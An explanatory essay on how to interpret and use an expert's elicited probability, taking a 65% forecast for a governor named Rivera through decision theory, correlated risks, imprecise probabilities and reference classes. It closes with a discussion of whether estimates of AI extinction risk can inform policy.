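Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A Cautionary Note on Global Recalibration*, report a mathematical result that casts doubt on whether anyone can recalibrate probabilities from a calibration curve. One difficulty arises when a question has three or more possible outcomes. Suppose the expert gives Rivera a 40% chance of a comfortable win, a 25% chance of a narrow win and a 35% chance of not winning. With a = 2.2, the formula changes these to 29%, 8% and 20%, which add up to less than 60%. It also changes the expert's 65% for a win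 of either kind to 80%, although the new probabilities for the two kinds of win add up to only 37%.

A different formula would not solve this. Let f(p) be the corrected value of any stated probability p, and let the outcomes have probabilities x, y and 1 − x − y. If the corrected probabilities always add up to 1, then

f(x) + f(y) + f(1 − x − y) = 1.

Treating the first two outcomes as one gives

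f(x + y) + f(1 − x − y) = 1,

so f(x + y) must equal f(x) + f(y). If f never falls as p rises, the only rule that satisfies this for every x and y is f(p) = p, which changes nothing. Any real correction will therefore break the rules of probability on some questions.

If the expert's record consists of yes-or-no forecasts, an analyst can first correct the 65% for a Rivera win, then divide the corrected figure between a comfortable and a narrow win in the expert's original ratio of 40 to 25. The resulting probabilities add up to 100%, but they depend on which question the analyst corrects first.

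### Human and AI forecasters

In at least one direct comparison, AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that on questions from May to August 2026 on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025. An overall score doesn't show how well calibrated the bots are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on questions about general knowledge, reading, reasoning and life expectancy. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. Like people, they were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. These were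 older models and they weren't forecasting elections, but a client still needs to check a bot's calibration before relying on its 65% for Rivera, as with a pundit's. A bot can answer hundreds of test questions for this purpose in an afternoon.

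## When an elicited probability can be used like a physical chance

A client who has an expert's 65% for Rivera will usually want to use it in a calculation. Suppose a firm would make $1 million from a new office in the state if Rivera wins and lose $1.5 million otherwise. Its expected gain is

0.65 × $1,000,000 − 0.35 × $1,500,000 = $125,000,

so opening the office looks worthwhile. The sum would be the same if a wheel with a 65% orange sector were going to decide the firm's fate instead of the voters. That is a reasonable way to use the number for one office, but it can go badly wrong for a firm with offices in ten states.

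### One bet with fixed prizes

Belief and chance play the same role in the classic theories of rational choice. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a choice between two options should not depend on cases in which both give the same result. Savage proved from this and other axioms that a consistent person acts as if weighting the value of each outcome by its probability, even when that probability is only a belief.

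In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann combined beliefs and known chances in a single bet, using horse races, whose chances are unknown, and roulette wheels, whose chances are known. For example, a ticket might give its holder a roulette spin with a 40% chance of paying $100 if Rivera wins, and nothing otherwise. An expert who obeys the axioms and thinks Rivera has a 65% chance of winning treats this ticket as a 0.65 × 0.40 = 26% chance of $100. The expert would value it the same as a spin with a 65% chance of paying $100 that depends on an event they consider 40% likely.

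Under their main axiom, independence, someone who prefers X to Y should also prefer a coin toss between X and Z to one between Y and Z. People who prefer Ellsberg's known urn whichever colour they bet on violate at least one of these axioms, and Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, thought that many reasonable people would not wish to satisfy them all.

Howard Raiffa replied in the same year that a player can let a coin choose the colour. If r of the 100 balls in the unknown urn are red, and the player bets on red after heads and green after tails, the chance of winning is

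½ × r/100 + ½ × (100 − r)/100 = ½,

whatever r is. A player with a coin therefore has no reason to pay extra for the known urn.

Raiffa also argued that a bet on the side a person prefers must be worth at least as much to them as a 50% chance of winning. The encyclopedia article *Howard Raiffa* gives the example of someone who would rather bet on a boxer than on a wrestler, but would rather have a plain 50% gamble than either bet. This person would presumably prefer backing the boxer to letting a coin decide whom to back. But letting the coin decide gives a 50% chance of winning, so the person should also prefer the boxer to the plain gamble, which contradicts the original preference.

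The argument is weakest at the word "presumably", because people who dislike ambiguity may prefer to let the coin decide, which protects them from whatever they don't know about the boxer. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler later built a theory of choice in which such people are consistent. The coin also guarantees only a 50% chance of winning, so an expert who could bet either way on Rivera would get 50% from it, not 65%. Raiffa's argument is good advice for someone facing Ellsberg's urns, but it won't convince a person who rejects the independence axiom.

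Lewis's Principal Principle, that belief should match a known chance, is another link between the two. When the chance is unknown, a person's belief should equal the average of the chances they consider possible, weighted by how likely each one seems. Suppose the expert thinks that Rivera's chance is either 50% or 80%, and that these are equally likely. For a single bet the expert should then act on

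½ × 0.50 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.65,

exactly as with the wheel. The spread between 50% and 80% has no effect on this bet, but it does affect a second bet on a race with the same unknown chance.

### Ten spins and ten races

A wheel with a 65% orange sector stops on orange ten times running with probability

0.65¹⁰ = 0.013,

or 1.3%. Now suppose that ten governors in Rivera's position are seeking re-election, and the expert gives each a 65% chance. The expert thinks that all ten have the same chance of winning but doesn't know what it is, because nobody is sure how voters feel about incumbents this year.

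A convenient way to describe this uncertainty is a beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of the chance. The distribution Beta(6.5, 3.5) has a mean of 65% and a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Someone who holds it learns as if they had already seen 6.5 wins and 3.5 losses, so after w wins in n races their probability for the next race is

(6.5 + w) / (10 + n).

The probability that all ten governors win is therefore

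(6.5/10) × (7.5/11) × … × (15.5/19) = 0.054,

or 5.4%, about four times as high as for the wheel.

| | Wheel | Races |
|---|---|---|
| First one succeeds | 65% | 65% |
| Second succeeds, after a success | 65% | 68% |
| Second succeeds, after a failure | 65% | 59% |
| All ten succeed | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| All ten fail | 0.003% | 0.15% |
| Standard deviation of the number of successes | 1.5 | 2.0 |

An urn can model the races. It starts with 65 red and 35 black balls, and each ball drawn is returned with ten more of the same colour. The chance of red is 65% on the first draw and, after one red, 75/110 or 68% on the second. Every sequence of ten draws has the same probability as the matching sequence of wins and losses, even though the urn has no fixed hidden chance of red.

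Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, uses a smaller urn of this type to describe a student called Karl, whose chance of passing an exam rises each time he passes one and falls each time he fails. Someone who saw only the results could not tell whether they were changing Karl or gradually revealing a fixed ability. For the ten governors, the difference would matter to a donor, because money spent on the first race also helps the later ones if early wins create momentum, but not if they only reveal the public mood.

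### Compound risks

The gap between the wheel and the races comes from the variance of the unknown chance. For two races,

P(both win) = (average chance)² + variance of the chance,

which is 0.4225 + 0.0207, or 44.3%. Multiplying 65% by 65% leaves out the second term.

Ignoring the tendency of results to come together can make a risk look too small or too large. If a party is ruined only by losing all ten races, its risk of ruin is more than 50 times what the wheel implies. But a party that needs to win every race has a better chance than the wheel implies, because wins also tend to come together.

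A risk that recurs every year works the same way. Suppose engineers think a dam is equally likely to be sound, with no chance of failing, or flawed, with a 2% chance of failing each year. Its risk for the coming year is 1%. A steady 1% annual risk would give a 63% chance of failure within a century, but the dam's chance is 43%, because there is a 50% chance that it is sound. If it stands for 50 years, the probability that it is flawed falls to 27% and the risk for the next year to about 0.5%. By contrast, if a wheel is known to have a 1% sector, the chance of landing there on the next spin is still 1% after 50 spins that miss it.

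An analyst who needs the probability of a combination of events should therefore ask for more than the separate probabilities. One good question is, "If the first governor wins, what will you say about the second?" If p is the original probability and p₁ the expert's answer, then

s = (1 − p₁) / (p₁ − p)

gives the number of past races that the expert's opinion is worth in the beta model. An answer of 70% gives s = 6. The expert who says 65% again is treating the races as separate spins of a wheel, and the analyst should ask why one polling error couldn't affect them all.

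### Learning and the value of information

Once everyone agrees that 65% of a wheel is orange, no study of it can improve on that number before the spin. An expert's 65% may be worth improving. Suppose the firm considering an office could buy a private poll, which is equally likely to raise the expert's probability to 80% or lower it to 50%. At 80% the office has an expected gain of $500,000. At 50% it has an expected loss of $250,000, so the firm would stay out and gain nothing. With the poll, the firm's expected gain is

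½ × $500,000 + ½ × $0 = $250,000,

which is $125,000 more than without it. The firm should be willing to pay up to that much for the poll, assuming it cares only about average profit.

Other people can also know more about Rivera than the expert does. If a well-connected rival is eager to bet against Rivera, the expert has a reason to reconsider the 65%. This problem doesn't arise with a fair wheel, because nobody has better information about where it will stop.

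### The weight of evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of the evidence from its weight, which is roughly the amount of relevant evidence. New evidence always adds weight, even if it doesn't change the probability. Keynes thought that for some questions, such as the price of copper in twenty years, there was "no scientific basis" for calculating any probability.

A beta distribution can represent the weight of evidence behind a probability, at least when there is a series of similar events. Beta(65, 35) has the same mean as Beta(6.5, 3.5) but represents ten times as much evidence. Observing one win raises its mean only from 65% to 65.3%, and it puts the chance that all ten governors win at 1.7%, not far from the wheel's 1.3%. With enough such evidence, a belief behaves like a known chance even over a long series.

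Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin argued that the weight of evidence should matter to a single bet. In their example, Miss Julie can bet on three tennis matches. She knows a great deal about the players in the first match and thinks they are evenly matched. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is far better than the other, but not which one. She gives each player a 50% chance in every match, yet it seems reasonable for her to bet on the first match and refuse the same odds on the others.

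A defender of Savage can say that the matches differ in what Julie would learn from them. Suppose the same players meet again after the first-named player wins. If she originally thought every value of that player's chance equally likely in the second match, and only 5% or 95% possible in the third, her probability that this player will win again is:

- 50% in the first match
- 67% in the second
- about 90% in the third.

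She should pay more for a scouting report on the third match than on the first. But if she has to make a single bet now, without a report, the defender sees no reason for her to treat the three matches differently.

Gärdenfors and Sahlin recommended a more cautious rule. Julie should consider every probability that is reliable enough to take seriously, work out each option's expected value under the least favourable one, and choose the option for which that value is highest. If she thinks either player's chance in the second match could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, she will refuse to risk $10 to win $12 on either of them, because at 20% she would lose $5.60 on average. But if she judges each bet separately, she will refuse both, even though accepting both would guarantee her a $2 profit.

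### One number or a range?

Some philosophers think that thin evidence calls for a set of probabilities instead of a single one. James M. Joyce, for example, calls imprecise beliefs "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On this view, the expert's opinion about Rivera might be the set of all probabilities from 55% to 75%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the standard rule for learning, which is to update each probability in the set separately. A poll that doubles the odds of a Rivera win would raise 55% to 71% and 75% to 86%.

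Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would always have an exact probability. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to defend any particular probability that the next object will be toothpaste, so a range from 10% to 80% looks sensible. But suppose someone with that range for an event, such as rain tomorrow, hears in advance that two bets are coming, one straight after the other:

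| | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Accepting both bets guarantees $5, so refusing both is foolish. Someone with an exact probability accepts A if that probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so they always accept at least one. For the person with the wide range, A is unfavourable at 80% and B at 10%, and many rules for choosing with ranges allow them to refuse both.

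Elga considers several ways to rule this out:

- *Bet as if the probability were the midpoint, 45%.* The person must then value a $100 ticket on the event at exactly $45, which is just as hard to defend as an exact belief.
- *Narrow the range after each choice.* Refusing A would change the range to 60% to 80%, so the person would accept B. But refusing a bet is not evidence about rain, any more than putting on a raincoat is.
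- *Refuse A only with a plan to accept B, or judge the two choices as a sequence.* A person who cares only about money gets the same from B whether or not they were ever offered A, so a past refusal should make no difference.

The last of these seems the most open to dispute. People often have good reason to stick to plans, and a theory that leaves them out may require the wrong kind of consistency. Isaac Levi, who defended imprecise probabilities, accepted that a rational person could refuse both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices without them.

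This dispute has limited bearing on eliciting probabilities. Elga describes a perfectly rational person with unlimited computing power, not an expert who can't tell 63% from 68%. He also allows that two people with the same evidence might reasonably have different exact probabilities, so even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the evidence about Rivera supports only 65%. A client who uses a range can avoid the trap by looking at related bets together. For example, a client who can buy a $100 ticket on Rivera for $64 and sell an identical one for $66 can see the $2 profit without using any probability.

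### The reference-class problem

One objection to treating the expert's 65% like a physical chance is that the figure depends on which past races the expert chose for comparison, while a wheel seems to have only one probability of landing on a given outcome.

In 2007, Alan Hájek argued that this problem affects every major interpretation of probability, not only those that define it as a frequency. Chances also depend on which facts are taken into account. The wheel's 65% is the chance for an ordinary spin, and someone who knew its starting position and exact speed might give a very different figure. On this view, the wheel is special because everyone agrees which facts to use and nobody knows the others.

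In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) illustrate the problem with a rodeo. Only 10 of the 1,000 people there paid to get in. Nine of the ten boy scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout there. The probability that he sneaked in looks like 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether we compare him with the crowd, the scouts or the Canadians.

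These figures show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only Canadian scout. If 20 people had paid, the puzzle would remain. It is still worth checking what several classes imply together before choosing one of them.

Roth and Tolbert mainly argue that the problem shrinks when people make many predictions. Suppose two hospital models fit all the usual groups equally well, but for 1,000 patients one model gives a 30% chance of readmission and the other gives 50%. Those patients form a new reference class. If 42% of them return to hospital, the first model was 12 points too low for this group and the second was 8 points too high, and the hospital can correct both. So if two good models disagree widely about many patients, the data will eventually show that at least one is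 wrong. This doesn't help with a single patient, or with two experts who give Rivera 65% and 55%.

### Is there a true probability for Rivera?

Dawid sees little reason to think that adding detail would eventually make the estimate settle at a true chance for Rivera. He calls this hypothetical limit "deep" risk. With enough detail, no past race would match Rivera's. For a coin, enough detail about the thumb and the air might make the result predictable, so the probability would become 0 or 1.

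Dawid also tries starting from individual forecasts and testing them against groups of events. Suppose two forecasters use the same information about a very long series of events, and each is well calibrated on every subset that anyone could pick out using that information, such as all the Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Their forecasts must then become closer and closer as the series continues, even if we don't assume that true probabilities exist. But the result would still hold if the forecasts for any finite number of events were changed, so it doesn't determine the probability of any particular event.

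He concludes that objective individual risks do not exist. Asked how likely a prisoner is to commit a violent act if released, he would use everything he knew to give the odds at which he would bet. Other people would have reason to trust the number if his earlier forecasts had passed suitable calibration tests. He adds that it may be wise to ignore some details about the prisoner, because forecasts based on a few simple facts are easier to show to be calibrated, though they are less specific. Rivera takes this as an argument for staying close to the base rate unless the expert has a record of improving on it.

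### Keeping two kinds of uncertainty apart

Risk analysts often separate epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge) from aleatory uncertainty (randomness) by calculating in two layers. In a simple version of the ten races, the outer layer lists the possible values of the shared chance, and the inner layer gives the probability of ten wins for each value.

| Shared chance | Probability of this value | All ten win |
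|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 50% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 25% | 10.7% |
| Weighted average | | 3.4% |

A client who has to make one decision about all ten races should use 3.4%. The separate rows help in deciding what to investigate, because a good survey of attitudes to incumbents could help identify the right row but would not remove the luck in each race. The division between luck and what can be learned is partly a modelling choice, since with better data on each state an analyst could know some of what this table treats as luck.

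Probability ranges for a single event need more care. Dawid criticises an argument by Hart, Michie and Cooke, who studied tools for predicting violence. They considered a card game that a player has a known 75% chance of winning. They gave a 95% interval for the player's success rate of 66% to 82% over 100 deals, and 12% to 99% for a single deal. The success rate on a single deal can only be 0 or 100%, and the 75% chance is already known, so an interval like this confuses luck with ignorance of the chance.

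A clearer report would give the probability and what could change it, such as "65%, and a good private poll would probably move this to somewhere between 50% and 80%." Jeffrey Friedman, who ran the survey of security officials, and Richard Zeckhauser have suggested that analysts report how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people's estimates differ, and how much new information might move the estimate. An expert who says 65% after months of research would then give a very different report from one who says it after a glance at the polls.

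### Declining to give a number

Sometimes nobody knows enough to give a useful probability. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), Granger Morgan distinguishes topics with experts whose knowledge supports predictions from topics without such experts. He also considers words alone inadequate for describing uncertainty. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk based on the paper, he warns against using elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

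The economist Frank Knight had made a broader distinction in 1921, between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. Hansson, in *From the casino to the jungle*, thinks that real-life decisions are usually more like entering an unknown jungle than playing roulette, and that experts too often proceed as if they had reliable probabilities for everything. But Ellsberg quotes Kenneth Arrow's remark that Knight's uncertainties have "surprisingly many of the properties of ordinary probabilities".

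The firm still has to decide about its office if the expert refuses to give a number. It breaks even if Rivera has a 60% chance, so if it cares only about average profit, opening the office amounts to betting that the chance is higher. An expert who won't say "65%" may still be able to say whether 60% is too high or too low. A range of 62% to 68% is precise enough to favor opening the office, but a range of 55% to 75% includes the break-even point, so the firm should then consider paying for the poll, choosing a smaller office or waiting until after the election.

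### The dispute over AI extinction probabilities

Probabilities that AI will cause human extinction are an extreme case, because there are no past examples and the stakes are enormous. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on them, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and a number without one has no authority. They don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability, and they accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers.

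Past cases, theory and personal judgment are three possible grounds for treating an elicited probability of losing control of a superintelligent machine like a physical chance. Past cases don't justify it, because the industrial revolution and the extinction of animals are weak evidence about whether people would lose control of such a machine. Theory doesn't help much either. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining the frequency of small impacts with physics, but nobody has a comparable model of technology and government. The remaining ground is personal judgment, and people's judgments differ widely.

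Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The table shows both groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Skilled forecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

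Few participants changed their minds. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so these figures no longer indicate what experts think, but they show how far apart well-informed people could remain after a long discussion.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good forecasting record would help. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that no one could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

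This conclusion is too strong. The overall score barely reflects the difference between the two forecasters because most of the questions in the example are about ordinary events, on which they agree. An analyst who looked only at the second forecaster's 1% answers would find that about 0.5% of those events happened, and could detect the gap with roughly 2,600 independent outcomes. Collecting that many is feasible in fields with many rare events, such as insurance. It isn't possible for extinction, and it is hard to know whether skill at forecasting other rare events would carry over.

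The podcast episode Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) says the essay gets the basics of Bayesian reasoning wrong. This largely doesn't answer the essay's objection, because Savage's axioms only require a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another, and that doesn't make 3% or 0.38% a good basis for a law. Hickman (2024), who works at Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events can be useful to policy alongside tools like scenario planning, and that they make it possible to see who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI milestones, but a forecaster could be excellent at predicting what AI systems will be able to do and still have no record on whether people will lose control of them.

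In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but argues that averages mislead when the probabilities in a chain of steps are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%. The average is about 1%, although neither possibility is close to that. For one decision with fixed stakes, 1% is still the number to use, for the same reason that 65% was right when Rivera's chance was either 50% or 80%. But the average doesn't show how valuable it would be to find out which figure is correct.

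Whether the disagreement matters depends on the policy. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of extinction. If it costs one ten-thousandth of the loss from extinction, it is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.02%, and the median expert and the median forecaster in the tournament would both support it. If it costs one hundredth of that loss, the risk has to be above 2%, and they would disagree. This calculation assumes that everyone can agree on how bad extinction would be. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some people give it a nearly infinite negative value, in which case almost any probability would justify almost any policy.

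The assumption that a measure would halve the risk also needs evidence. A reader of the essay commented that policy makers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, which they can't learn from a single probability of doom. That probability already depends on forecasters' guesses about what companies and governments will do about safety. An expert could think the risk is low because strict laws are likely to pass, so quoting that low number as a reason not to pass them would be a mistake.

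Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development and think that doing so would probably increase the risk. Another reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also work well if the risk is high. This seems right. The tournament's numbers can't be used like the sectors of a wheel, but their unreliability is no more reason to assume a risk of 0.01% than a risk of 10%.
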